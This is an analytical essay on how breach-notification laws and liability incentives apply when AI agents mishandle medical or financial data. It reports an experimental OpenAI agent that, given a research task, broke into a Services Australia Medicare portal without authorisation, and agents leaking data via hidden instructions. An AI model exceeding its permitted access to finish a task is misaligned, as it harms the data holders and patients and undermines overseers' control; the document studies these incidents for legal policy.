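When an AI agent mishandles personal data, the organisation responsible may have to tell the people affected, a regulator or both. This duty applies only if the event meets the legal definition of a *breach*. Laws differ most on whether an event is a breach when no data reached an outsider.

### How the laws define a breach

Under section 164.402 of the HIPAA rules, a breach is any acquisition, access, use or disclosure of PHI that the Privacy Rule does not permit and that compromises the data's security or privacy. HHS presumes that a violation of this kind is a breach unless the organisation shows a low probability of compromise. Its assessment must cover at least four factors:

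- what the data reveal, and how easily someone could identify the patient from them;
- who used or received the data without permission;
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed them;
- how far the organisation has since reduced the risk.

The clinic whose agent forwarded a file to an attacker will fail this test. If the agent had mistakenly sent the file to another clinic, and that clinic had confirmed in writing that it had deleted the file unread, the probability of compromise might well have been low.

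HIPAA leaves organisations some discretion over reporting, because they carry out the four-factor assessment themselves. They must also report breaches that affect fewer than 500 people, though they can report these to HHS later. Hall (2026), in *Transparency, accountability and data protection*, therefore overstates the difference from European law by praising HIPAA for leaving organisations no discretion, on the grounds that its reporting duties depend on whether a breach affects 500 people.

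Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. The controller must notify the supervisory authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.

The US financial rules are narrower in places. The FTC's Safeguards Rule requires a report when someone acquires the unencrypted information of at least 500 consumers without their authorisation. The FTC presumes that information was acquired if someone accessed it without authorisation, unless the firm has reliable evidence that it was not. Regulation S-P covers unauthorised access to or use of customer information, but a firm need not notify customers if it investigates and finds that substantial harm or inconvenience is unlikely. Banks must tell their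 federal regulator about computer incidents that seriously disrupt their business, and tell customers if misuse of sensitive information has happened or is reasonably possible.

### An agent reads too much but sends nothing

HHS said in 2013 that violations of the minimum necessary standard can be breaches. So if a clinic's scheduling agent opens a patient's diagnoses to move an appointment, the clinic has to assess the event or find an exception that applies.

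The most promising exception covers unintentional access by a workforce member or a "person acting under the authority" of a covered entity or business associate. The access must be in good faith and within the scope of that authority, and no further improper use or disclosure may follow. HHS gives the example of a billing employee who opens a nurse's misdirected email, notices the mistake and deletes it. The exception doesn't cover a receptionist who browses patient files to learn about a friend's treatment.

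Read literally, the exception can't cover software, because software is neither a workforce member nor a person. The clinic could try to apply it to the humans and companies behind the agent. If the agent is a tool, the receptionist who set the task is the one who accessed the file, and did so in good faith without meaning to open the diagnoses. If a vendor hosts the agent, the clinic could argue that the exception covers the vendor, because a company counts as a person and HHS has said that a business associate can act under a covered entity's authority.

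Neither argument works well for an agent that runs on the clinic's own computers and starts its tasks overnight, with no receptionist involved. It would be strange if the exception depended on who owned the server. Both arguments also weaken if the agent opens whole files every day, because a clinic that knows this can hardly call the next time unintentional. If the agent saves a diagnosis to its long-term memory and uses it in a later session, that further use may rule out the exception.

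The clinic may not need the exception. If the file stayed within companies bound by HIPAA and nobody looked at it, the four factors point to a low probability of compromise. But the clinic has the burden of proof either way, so it needs a record showing that the agent sent nothing.

Under the GDPR, this kind of excessive access breaks the data minimisation principle but isn't necessarily a breach of security. If the clinic gave the agent a login that opened every file, the agent bypassed no control. If the agent found a way around a restriction, the access was unauthorised and therefore a breach, though perhaps one too minor to report. The controller must document even a breach that it doesn't have to report.

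Similarly, a broker covered by Regulation S-P would rarely have to notify customers if the data never reached anyone else, even if the agent's access was unauthorised. The FTC's presumption makes this argument harder for a mortgage broker, which would need reliable evidence that nobody acquired the information.

### An agent corrupts records

Deleting a patient's allergy note probably isn't a breach under HIPAA, because the definition doesn't mention alteration or destruction. An agent that was allowed to update the patient's record, but did it badly, was arguably still making a permitted use of the data.

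If the vendor's agent was not authorised to delete the note, the deletion is still a *security incident*, a HIPAA term that is wider than "breach" and includes unauthorised modification and destruction. The vendor must therefore report it to the clinic. The breach rule wouldn't require the clinic to tell the patient, although a doctor's professional duties might.

The GDPR covers this case, because its definition of a breach expressly includes accidental alteration and loss. However, few notified breaches involve altered data. The AEPD classed 20 of the breaches notified to it in June 2026 as affecting the integrity of data, compared with 418 affecting confidentiality and 108 affecting availability. One possible reason is that a wrong entry looks like any other, so it is less likely than a leaked file to prompt a complaint.

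The financial rules mostly don't require firms to report corrupted data. The Safeguards Rule requires a report only when someone acquires customer information, so it doesn't require one when an agent merely overwrites a customer's address. The banking rule covers harm to the integrity of information, but it requires a report only when the disruption is serious, as it might be if an agent scrambled thousands of account balances.

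### One agent passes data to another

HIPAA probably permits the clinic's scheduling agent to give the billing agent a visit code, but if the scheduling agent shares a psychiatric history, the clinic has to make the same assessment as for over-access. A second exception covers inadvertent disclosures between two authorised persons at the same organisation, but like the first, it refers to persons, not AI agents.

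Two agents on one screen may belong to different companies. If the billing agent runs on another vendor's servers, the clinic has disclosed the history outside the organisation. A business associate agreement with that vendor reduces the concern about the recipient under the second factor, but it doesn't make an excessive disclosure lawful.

Under the GDPR, the transfer is a breach if it bypassed an access control. Passing the history to an agent that only billing staff can query would give those staff access they should not have, which is a breach of security even if none of them has looked at it. Financial firms face a similar question under Regulation S-P, and the problem is more serious if the second agent answers customers, because it could repeat the information to one of them.

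### Deadlines

| Who must report | To whom | How soon | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA covered entity | Patients; HHS; local media if more than 500 residents of a state are affected | Without unreasonable delay and within 60 days; for breaches affecting fewer than 500 people, HHS within 60 days after the year ends | The day it knew, or with reasonable diligence would have known |
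| HIPAA business associate | The covered entity | Without unreasonable delay and within 60 days | The same |
| GDPR controller | The authority, unless risk is unlikely; the people affected, if the risk is high | 72 hours where feasible for the authority; without undue delay for people | Becoming aware |
| GDPR processor | The controller | Without undue delay | Becoming aware |
| Firm under the FTC Safeguards Rule | The FTC | As soon as possible and within 30 days | The day an employee, officer or other legal agent knew |
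| Firm under Regulation S-P | Affected customers | As soon as practicable and within 30 days | Becoming aware that unauthorised access or use is at least reasonably likely |
| Vendor of a Regulation S-P firm | The firm | As soon as possible and within 72 hours | Becoming aware of the breach |
| Bank | Its federal regulator | As soon as possible and within 36 hours | Determining that a serious incident has occurred |

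State breach laws may add other deadlines. In the EU, the Commission has proposed GDPR amendments that would give controllers 96 hours to report a breach and require them to tell the authority only about high-risk breaches, but these amendments are not law.

The 72-hour limit is tight for an incident involving an agent. ISMS Forum's *Guía [práctica] para la gestión de brechas de datos personales*, a Spanish guide for controllers, notes that they must understand the breach, manage it and decide whom to tell within that time. However, the GDPR lets a controller notify first and supply the details in stages.

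### When does an organisation discover a breach?

Under HIPAA, a covered entity is treated as knowing what any member of its workforce or any legal agent knows, except the person who committed the breach. An AI agent is neither a workforce member nor a legal agent, so if it logs that it emailed the wrong patient, the clinic isn't treated as knowing on that basis alone. But the 60-day notification period can start before anyone reads the entry, because the clinic would have found it by reviewing its logs, as the Security Rule requires.

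The vendor's status also changes the deadline. Suppose the vendor discovers a leak on March 1. If the vendor is the clinic's legal agent, the clinic counts as knowing that day too and must notify patients by April 30. If the vendor is an independent contractor, it may have until April 30 to tell the clinic, which could then have until June 29 to notify patients. These deadlines are outer limits, and waiting that long without a reason would be unlawful.

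HHS counts the notification deadline from when an organisation learns of the incident, not from when it finishes investigating. The letters Serviceaide sent to Catholic Health's patients in May 2025 therefore appear to have been late. Even if Serviceaide and Catholic Health had each taken a full 60 days in turn after the November 2024 discovery, the letters would have been due in mid-March, unless law enforcement had requested a delay.

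If an operator keeps no logs, its reporting deadline may never start because it may never discover the breach. A stranger who receives a file from an agent by email may call the clinic, but nobody calls when an agent silently opens identifiers, as several models did in the tests by Lee and colleagues. HHS could argue that a diligent clinic would have kept logs and found the problem, but it would struggle to say on which day. The Safeguards Rule is weaker here because its deadline starts only when the firm actually knows of the breach, although a firm that fails to log its users' activity violates another part of the rule.

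According to the EDPB, the GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach starts when the controller is reasonably certain that one has occurred. The EDPB also expects controllers to have ways of detecting breaches. A controller that can't detect them may violate the GDPR's security duty without ever missing the reporting deadline, which could give companies a reason not to look.

In its guidance on agents, the AEPD asks controllers to limit memory and logs, pseudonymise records and set retention periods, according to LetsLaw's summary, *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI*. A clinic can follow this guidance and still keep a record of what the agent did by logging which file the agent opened, when, for what task and where it sent anything, without copying the file's contents.

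### Spain's first notification

On 14 September 2026, Francisco Pérez Bes of the AEPD announced in a blog post that the authority had received its first notification of a personal data breach carried out with an AI agent. An outside attacker used the agent, which ran on a well-known language model. The agent searched generic files for vulnerabilities, logged in, and then looked on its own for flaws in the application. It found one that let it modify personal data and access invoices (Constantin, 2026, *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent*).

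This account comes from the organisation the attacker broke into, and the AEPD had not yet analysed it. The authority named neither the organisation nor the model. Pérez Bes added that the choice of model does not mean it was compromised or that its provider built it for malicious use, and warned that one notification does not show a trend.

The case easily fits the GDPR's definition of a breach, because an outsider gained access and could change data. The controller whose system the attacker entered had to report it, just as it would have if no agent had been used. *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque* (Vázquez Paredes, 2026) reports the AEPD's view that AI makes known techniques faster, larger in scale and more adaptable but does not create new threats. The added speed matters for reporting, and Pérez Bes told organisations to review response times designed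 for manual attacks and to cover AI-assisted attacks explicitly in their risk analyses.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The break-in involved no malicious attacker and happened after OpenAI asked an experimental model, during internal training and evaluation, to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria.

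The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service's server without an account or password. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
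|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security team sees the email |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the incident public |

Albanese said the access happened on 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The time difference probably explains the date, since it was early morning on 19 June in Canberra.

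OpenAI found the intrusion only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to review earlier training runs. It then waited about four weeks before emailing an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where no one noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of the incident only nine days after the email.

The agent accessed internal files and aggregate statistics and wrote files to the server, but OpenAI has found no evidence that it accessed anyone's medical records. OpenAI said in its email of 10 September that the review had also found no evidence of access to credentials, but its later statement, reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

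In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI wrote, "We are sorry and working to do better in the future." Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company said it had held off because it wanted to give the government a full account, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The GDPR's staged notification is meant to prevent this delay.

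#### Did OpenAI have to tell anyone?

OpenAI probably had no duty under Australian privacy law to report its access to the portal. The Privacy Act 1988 requires the organisation that holds personal information to report an *eligible data breach*, which includes unauthorised access to that information that is likely to cause someone serious harm. Services Australia held the information in the portal, which OpenAI accessed without authorisation.

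Services Australia may not have had to notify anyone either. Aggregate statistics are not normally personal information, and nobody has shown that the agent reached anything else about patients. The credentials might be personal information if they identified members of staff. Hall suggests that the incident might also have fallen below the UK's reporting threshold, because the data were not sensitive and the incident arguably caused no harm. More simply, there was no personal data breach to report if the agent reached no personal data.

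Other reporting laws have the same gap. Australia's critical infrastructure law requires those responsible for the affected asset to report cyber incidents. HIPAA and the GDPR likewise place the duty first on the organisation whose data someone accessed. California's SB 53 does require the developer to report, but it counts a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured.

This arrangement relies on the victim finding out first. Hugging Face did, but Services Australia had not noticed its breach after almost three months. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

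With no clear legal duty to disclose, the company applied its own criterion. It decided, for example, that its agents' activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare did not qualify because it "seemed consistent with public access". That may be right, but the institute did not know about the decision and so could not check it.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. On reporting, the review recommended only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) described this as a mandate in its headline. The published review creates no new duty and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes'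 *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic told the parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. A useful rule would require the operator of an intruding agent to tell the victim as well as the government, because the victim can't fix the flaw or begin its own notifications until it knows about the intrusion.

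## Do these laws reward containment?

A clinic that discovers a leak by its AI agent has to pay for notification letters, lawyers and perhaps a penalty, but it usually pays nothing if it never notices the leak. Containing the agent costs money whether or not a leak is discovered, so a company that cares only about its finances will do it if it costs less than the payments it expects to avoid. Most hospitals and banks also care about their patients and customers, but the laws work mainly through money, so it matters how a purely self-interested company would respond to them.

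### How large a penalty has to be

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that how strongly a penalty deters depends on its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. In 1998 A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell applied this idea to damages. If a company pays for only some of the harms it causes, it will take too little care unless each payment is larger than the harm it covers. For a harm *H* and a probability *p* of having to pay, the right payment is *H* ÷ *p*.

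Suppose a leak does $10 million of harm to patients, and the clinic has to pay after 30% of leaks. The right payment is about $33.3 million, because the clinic then pays $10 million per leak on average. If it pays only $10 million when caught, each leak costs it an average of $3 million, and it will skip precautions that cost much less than the harm they would prevent.

Neither HIPAA nor the GDPR has a rule that multiplies penalties to account for the many leaks that go undetected, although GDPR fines must be "dissuasive". *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), written before the EU adopted the GDPR, notes that a firm must believe it has a considerable chance of getting caught for a fine to dissuade it, and that a €1 million fine does not dissuade a company with billions in profit.

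Shavell also explained in 1984 why liability can deter poorly even when damages are set at the right amount. Some defendants can't pay. A vendor with $2 million in assets can lose at most $2 million, so it has no financial reason to worry more about leaking 200 clinics' files than one clinic's. Harm may also be spread too thinly for anyone to sue. An agent that needlessly reads 5,000 files wrongs each patient slightly, and none has much reason to hire a lawyer. Some injurers are never identified, such as the stranger who wrote the hidden instructions, or a clinic whose leak a patient can't tell from a dozen others.

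### Would a clinic buy the control?

The system that holds an agent's emails to unfamiliar addresses for approval costs $100,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious leak from 5% to 1%. If 30% of leaks come to light, the system lowers the clinic's yearly chance of having to pay by 30% of 4 percentage points, or 1.2 percentage points. All of these probabilities are assumptions, since nobody has measured them for agents.

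The payment might be a settlement like OSF Healthcare's. HHS announced in July 2026 that OSF had paid $552,250 over an attack that exposed 53,907 people's data, about $10 a person. At that rate, the control saves the clinic about $6,600 a year, so the clinic doesn't buy it. OSF's settlement was fairly large, since Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *OCR Enforcement Activity* gives a median of $90,000 for the settlements OCR reached from the start of 2024.

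A settlement is only part of what a leak costs. IBM (2026) studied 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, and its estimates include the costs of investigation, notification and lost business. The average breach in the United States cost $11.5 million, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. If a leak costs the clinic that much, the control saves it $138,000 a year, so the clinic buys it. It would still do so as long as at least 22% of leaks came to light.

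Other estimates fall in between. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) used public records of security incidents to estimate a median loss of almost $3 million. IBM's worldwide average for health care was $6.64 million, according to Saul Ewing's *Three Healthcare Cybersecurity Items*.

| Payment after a leak that comes to light | Amount | Yearly saving from the control | Does the clinic buy it? |
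|---|---|---|---|
| Median OCR settlement | $90,000 | $1,080 | No |
| OSF's settlement | $552,250 | $6,627 | No |
| Highest annual HIPAA limit for one provision | $2,134,831 | $25,618 | No |
| Median loss (Cyentia Institute) | About $3 million | $36,000 | No |
| Average for health care worldwide (IBM) | $6.64 million | $79,680 | No |
| Average for the United States (IBM) | $11.5 million | $138,000 | Yes |

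Only IBM's US figure justifies the control, and that figure has serious limits. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* notes that the sample was not statistical and probably over-represented organisations with mature security programmes. The researchers extrapolated costs instead of taking them from financial records, and didn't test whether the organisations that declined to take part differed from those that did. IBM also sells the kinds of security product that its findings support. An agent that emails one patient's file to a stranger won't cost the clinic anything like $11.5 million.

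On the other hand, Cyentia's median is probably too low, because an expected cost should include rare disasters, which a median doesn't reflect. Cyentia puts the more extreme losses at about $32 million. If a breach cost that much, the control would save $384,000 a year. Losses have also grown. In 2016 the security writer Bruce Schneier cited research that put the cost of a typical incident below $200,000, and concluded in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think* that underspending on security and paying for the breaches often made business sense.

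However, much of IBM's $11.5 million has little to do with penalties. Among organisations in its study whose staff had incidents with unapproved AI tools, only about one in five paid a regulatory fine. If the clinic's leaks led to penalties at the same rate, the expected saving from avoiding an OSF-sized settlement would fall from $6,600 to about $1,300. A clinic that buys the control is therefore mostly protecting itself from lawsuits, repairs and lost business.

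Penalties also come late. OSF discovered the attack in April 2021 and paid more than five years later. Ambry Genetics discovered a phishing attack in January 2020 and agreed to pay $700,000 in September 2026, as Saul Ewing reports. The managers who set the security budget may have left by then.

### Do notification laws make companies more careful?

No study has yet measured whether liability makes companies contain AI agents. The closest evidence comes from older data breach laws, especially state laws that require companies to notify the people affected.

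*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) found that these laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1%, based on complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. States adopted the laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in states with a law to changes in states that did not yet have one, while accounting for fixed differences between states and for national trends.

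The laws could have had this effect because companies improved their security to avoid sending embarrassing letters, or because people who received the letters froze their credit before a thief could use it. Romanosky and colleagues could not separate the two explanations, and only the first involves containment. Freezing credit doesn't help much when an agent leaks a psychiatric history, because the patient has no similar way to block its use.

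Kesari (2023), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, estimated the effects of different legal requirements separately. He used synthetic control, which compares each state with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path before the law changed. Duties to notify state regulators reduced identity theft reports by about 10%, while basic notification duties and rights to sue each reduced them by 3–5%. Laws that made companies report even low-risk breaches increased identity theft reports by about 5%.

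Kesari's result suggests that telling a regulator about an agent's leak matters more than telling the public. It also counts against requiring a notice to patients every time an agent opens a field it didn't need. But he still measures identity theft, and victims don't report all of it.

Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches after states passed notification laws, nor any later fall in misuse of the data. This is more discouraging, because the number of breaches is closer to what containment would change. That number is also harder to measure, because notification laws reveal hidden breaches and can raise the reported count even as actual breaches fall. Romanosky and colleagues avoided counting breaches for that reason.

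Breach notification is supposed to work partly by making companies fear losing customers. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested this on Home Depot, where thieves stole 56 million card numbers in 2014. They compared 188 stores that had a rival Lowe's within three miles with 114 that did not, reasoning that angry customers could more easily leave the first group. Over 20 weeks, they found no sign that the stores near a Lowe's lost revenue.

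The result for store visits is precise enough to rule out a relative fall of more than about 5%. The revenue result is much less precise and can't rule out a fall of 15%. The comparison would also miss any loss of customers that affected both groups of stores equally. Still, it doesn't suggest that reputation is a strong deterrent, and a patient whose only nearby hospital leaks a file has even less choice than a shopper.

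### What happened in hospitals

The most relevant legal change for agent vendors came in 2013, when HHS's new HIPAA rules made business associates directly liable. Yaraghi and Gopal (2018), in *Profiles in patient privacy protection*, studied 1,819 breaches that each affected more than 500 people and estimated that the change prevented 165 breaches at business associates.

That estimate is weaker than it looks, because most of it comes from a rise in covered entities' breaches, from 13.27 to 22.57 a month. Business associates' breaches fell only from 3.57 to 2.84 a month, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Yaraghi and Gopal assumed that without the new rules business associates' breaches would have followed the same trend as covered entities', and that the rules did not affect covered entities. But the rules did affect them, because in the same package HHS began to presume that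 an improper disclosure was a breach, which could have led hospitals to report more. The study is therefore modest evidence that direct liability restrains vendors, but it doesn't reliably show the size of the effect.

Rewarding one safeguard can also backfire. Some states excuse companies from notifying people if the lost data was encrypted. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, used these exemptions to study why hospitals adopted encryption between 2005 and 2008, and what data losses followed. Hospitals with encryption had no fewer publicised data losses, and had more losses through fraud and missing equipment. Miller and Tucker suggest that staff may have become careless. In one case, a nurse kept the password with a laptop holding 28,400 patients' details, and someone stole both.

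Kesari's results also suggest that notification laws shouldn't exempt encrypted data, since states that applied their laws to it had about 10% fewer reports of identity theft. An encryption exemption makes even less sense for AI agents, because an agent has to read the data to do its work, and encryption doesn't stop it from emailing a readable copy.

Liability can also fail to reward containment because buyers don't respond to security. Marti (2024) found that health care providers did not appear to choose technology for its security. They mostly relied on purchasing groups or bought what the local market leader used, even though vulnerable products led to more breaches. A vendor that builds better limits into its scheduling agent may therefore gain few customers by doing so.

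Extra security may also harm patients. According to Alder, editor of *The HIPAA Journal*, one study associated the changes hospitals made after a breach with a rise of 0.23 to 0.36 percentage points in the share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days. The researchers warned against measures that slow clinicians down. An approval step that makes sense for a scheduling agent could be dangerous for one that alerts doctors to a failing heart.

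### What is known about GDPR fines

Research on GDPR fines has so far produced little evidence on whether they deter violations. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a literature review, found that fines were the most studied topic and ranged from €90 to €50 million. Much of this work compares fines between countries or tries to predict them, which doesn't show whether companies protected data better afterwards.

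*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* (2024) examined how much people used websites after the GDPR began to apply. Seven to nine months later, around the time France fined Google €50 million, use was furthest below what the researchers would otherwise have expected. The study doesn't attribute the fall to the fine, because other things were changing too. Website traffic is also weak evidence of whether a clinic restricts its agent's login.

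GDPR fines could in principle be large enough to reward containment. With the same assumed probabilities, a fine at the lower fixed ceiling of €10 million would make the control worth about €120,000 a year to the clinic. However, authorities rarely impose fines close to that ceiling.

### It can pay not to look

The clinic has a cheaper option than buying the control, which is to keep fewer logs. Suppose that without them only 10% of leaks come to light, mostly because a stranger calls the clinic. Using IBM's US figure, the clinic's expected yearly costs are:

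| What the clinic does | Control | Expected payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps logs, no control | $0 | $172,500 | $172,500 |
| Keeps logs, buys the control | $100,000 | $34,500 | $134,500 |
| Keeps few logs, no control | $0 | $57,500 | $57,500 |

The clinic spends the least by choosing the option that is worst for patients. The large payment that justified the control also gives the clinic a reason not to look for leaks.

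The best reply is that several laws, including HIPAA, the FTC's Safeguards Rule and the SEC's record-keeping rules, require records whether or not anything leaks. In the example, the clinic would prefer to keep logs and buy the control only if the expected penalty for missing logs exceeded $77,000 a year. An inspector can find missing logs by asking for them, so the chance of detection could be high. But this depends on an inspector asking, and OCR has been announcing fewer settlements.

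The GDPR requires companies to be able to prove that their security was appropriate, and logs can help them do so. This gives careful companies a reason to keep logs, but careless companies have a reason to delete them because the logs could show that their security was inadequate.

### Policies that don't limit anything

A company can also spend its money on documents that would look good in an investigation. An AI policy, an annual risk assessment and a training video don't stop an agent from emailing patient information, but they are cheaper than rebuilding the agent's access to patient files, and a regulator can check them quickly.

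In IBM's study, 32% of the organisations had a finished AI governance policy, and 40% applied access controls to their AI models and data. Among those that had an AI-related breach, 92% lacked proper access controls for AI, according to Emerging Europe. These figures don't show that the controls would have prevented the breaches, because the study doesn't report the same figure for organisations without such a breach.

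Documentation still has some value, because a clinic that honestly assesses its agent will notice if the agent can read every file and email anyone. The problem arises when a regulator accepts the assessment without checking whether the clinic acted on it. HIPAA requires the clinic to reduce the risks it finds, so OCR can already demand more than paperwork. To enforce that requirement well, OCR would need to test what the agent's login gives it access to.

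### Contracts that move the cost

An *indemnity* is a promise to cover someone else's losses. A clinic might ask its vendor to indemnify it for leaks the agent causes, and the vendor will usually try to cap what it owes. How they split the losses matters for deterrence because the vendor can often prevent a leak more cheaply than any clinic can.

Suppose a vendor serves 200 clinics and could block emails to unknown addresses for all of them for $200,000 a year. That is $1,000 per clinic, compared with $100,000 each if the clinics did it alone. With the same assumed probabilities and no cap on the vendor's liability, the block would save the vendor $27.6 million a year at IBM's US figure. If the contract caps its liability to each clinic at $30,000, the block saves it only $72,000 a year, which is less than the block costs, so the vendor doesn't build it.

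Clinics are unlikely to pay the vendor $1,000 each for the block, because most accept standard terms, and Marti's findings suggest that they wouldn't compare vendors on security anyway. The cap wouldn't matter if both sides understood the risk and could bargain easily.

A contractual liability cap doesn't bind the HHS Office for Civil Rights or, under the GDPR, the patient, so it affects only how the companies split the cost. But a clinic with an unlimited indemnity from a rich vendor has less reason to restrict the agent's access, so a sensible contract makes each side pay for the failures it can prevent.

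### Patients who cannot sue

US federal courts hear a claim for damages only if the claimant has suffered a concrete harm, a requirement called *standing*. The leading case is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. A car dealer refused to sell one of them, Sergio Ramirez, a car after seeing the warning. TransUnion had sent reports on only 1,853 of the 8,185 to other businesses during the period at issue.

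The Supreme Court held 5–4 that only those 1,853 had standing to seek damages over the false warnings. It compared the others to people named in a defamatory letter that the writer left in a desk drawer instead of sending.

Patients whose files an agent read unnecessarily but never sent to anyone would struggle to bring a claim in federal court, even if Congress let them sue. Their position looks much like that of someone defamed in a letter that was never sent. A patient whose file reached a stranger is better placed to sue, because the Supreme Court listed disclosure of private information among the harms the law has traditionally recognised. Lower courts disagree about cases where thieves have the data but may not have used it. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), a federal appeals court let an employee sue after criminals posted her data online.

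This gap matters less because state courts don't have to follow the federal rule on standing, and regulators don't need to show that a patient suffered harm. Kesari's finding that private rights to sue had a small effect also suggests that patients' lawsuits were never the main deterrent. But that leaves regulators as the main deterrent to over-access, and they seldom learn about it.

### Model developers out of reach

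A developer that makes its model better at ignoring hidden instructions protects every clinic that uses the model, but does little to reduce its own liability. HIPAA doesn't cover a developer that never receives PHI, product liability law rarely covers a leaked file, and the developer's contract with the vendor may cap any remaining liability.

Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog criticise this kind of arrangement in their book *Breached!* (2022). According to Kesari's summary, they argue that data security law fails because it concentrates on the organisations that suffer breaches instead of the companies that make vulnerable software or devices. They wrote before AI agents were common, but the criticism fits agents well.

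The main counterargument is that developers have improved security even though no court has made a developer pay for a leak through a customer's agent. Newer models resist prompt injection far better than older ones. Business customers want agents they can trust with their email, and developers publish their test results to win their business. OpenAI also began tightening its containment before anyone sued it over the Hugging Face attack. Competition and embarrassment therefore give developers some of the same incentive that liability would. That incentive is strongest for failures that testers and journalists can see and weakest for those that go unnoticed.

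### Credit for good practice

A 2021 statute, Public Law 116-321, is meant to reward precautions directly. When HHS sets a HIPAA penalty or negotiates a settlement over security, it must consider whether the organisation had *recognised security practices* in place for at least the previous 12 months. These include standards and guidance from NIST, and practices developed under a 2015 cybersecurity law. The statute doesn't give immunity, and HHS cannot raise a penalty because an organisation lacked such practices.

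The 12-month requirement prevents a clinic from earning credit by writing a policy the week after a leak. But a discount can't be worth more than the penalty it reduces. In the example, a clinic without the control has a 1.5% chance of paying a penalty each year (5% × 30%), so even forgiving an OSF-sized settlement entirely would save it only about $8,300 a year on average.

A clinic could also earn the credit by following NIST's general guidance for its laptops and servers while still giving its agent access to every file. That guidance has long recommended least privilege, but it doesn't say how to apply it to an agent that reads hostile emails. Miller and Tucker's findings about encryption are a reason to take this risk seriously. HHS could reduce the problem by giving credit only when the practices cover the agent.

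Since 2018, companies in Ohio have had a defence against certain negligence claims over data breaches if their security programmes reasonably conform to a listed standard. This defence may be worth much more than a discount on a settlement, but it depends on meeting the standard, which may include little about agents.

### Insurers' terms

Insurance weakens deterrence if the premium stays the same whatever the company does. If the clinic's policy covers all breach costs above $100,000, the control saves the clinic only $1,200 a year in expected payments, and the insurer gets the rest of the benefit.

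An insurer can correct this by charging less to cover an agent with narrow access, or by refusing to cover one with broad access. Insurers already do this for ordinary security. In 2022 Travelers asked a federal court to cancel International Control Services' cyber policy, alleging that the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The company agreed to the cancellation. Insurers could ask similar questions about agents, such as whether they can email strangers without approval, and unlike OCR, they can ask every customer every year.

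Insurers find agent risks hard to price for now because they have few past losses to study, and some have responded by excluding AI from coverage. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. General liability policies often already exclude data breaches, so the wording of a clinic's cyber policy probably matters more.

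A hospital chain that loses its insurance cover to an exclusion has to bear the whole cost of a leak, which gives it a stronger reason to contain its agent. A small vendor may go bankrupt instead, so the exclusion leaves patients with less compensation and gives the vendor little more reason to be careful. Shavell's problem of defendants who can't pay would be a reason to require vendors to carry insurance before they handle medical or financial data.

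### Enforce the old laws or write new ones?

One position is that the existing laws are good enough and regulators should enforce them more. HIPAA, the GDPR and the financial rules already require limits on access, and a new law would take years to pass and interpret. Yaraghi and Gopal expected that investigating breaches affecting fewer than 500 people would reduce breaches further. Kesari concluded that market pressure alone is unlikely to deter breaches and that regulators have an important role.

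But catching more leaks would not be enough; settlements would also have to be larger. Even if OCR caught every leak and collected a settlement as large as OSF's each time, the control would save the clinic about $22,000 a year, far less than it costs.

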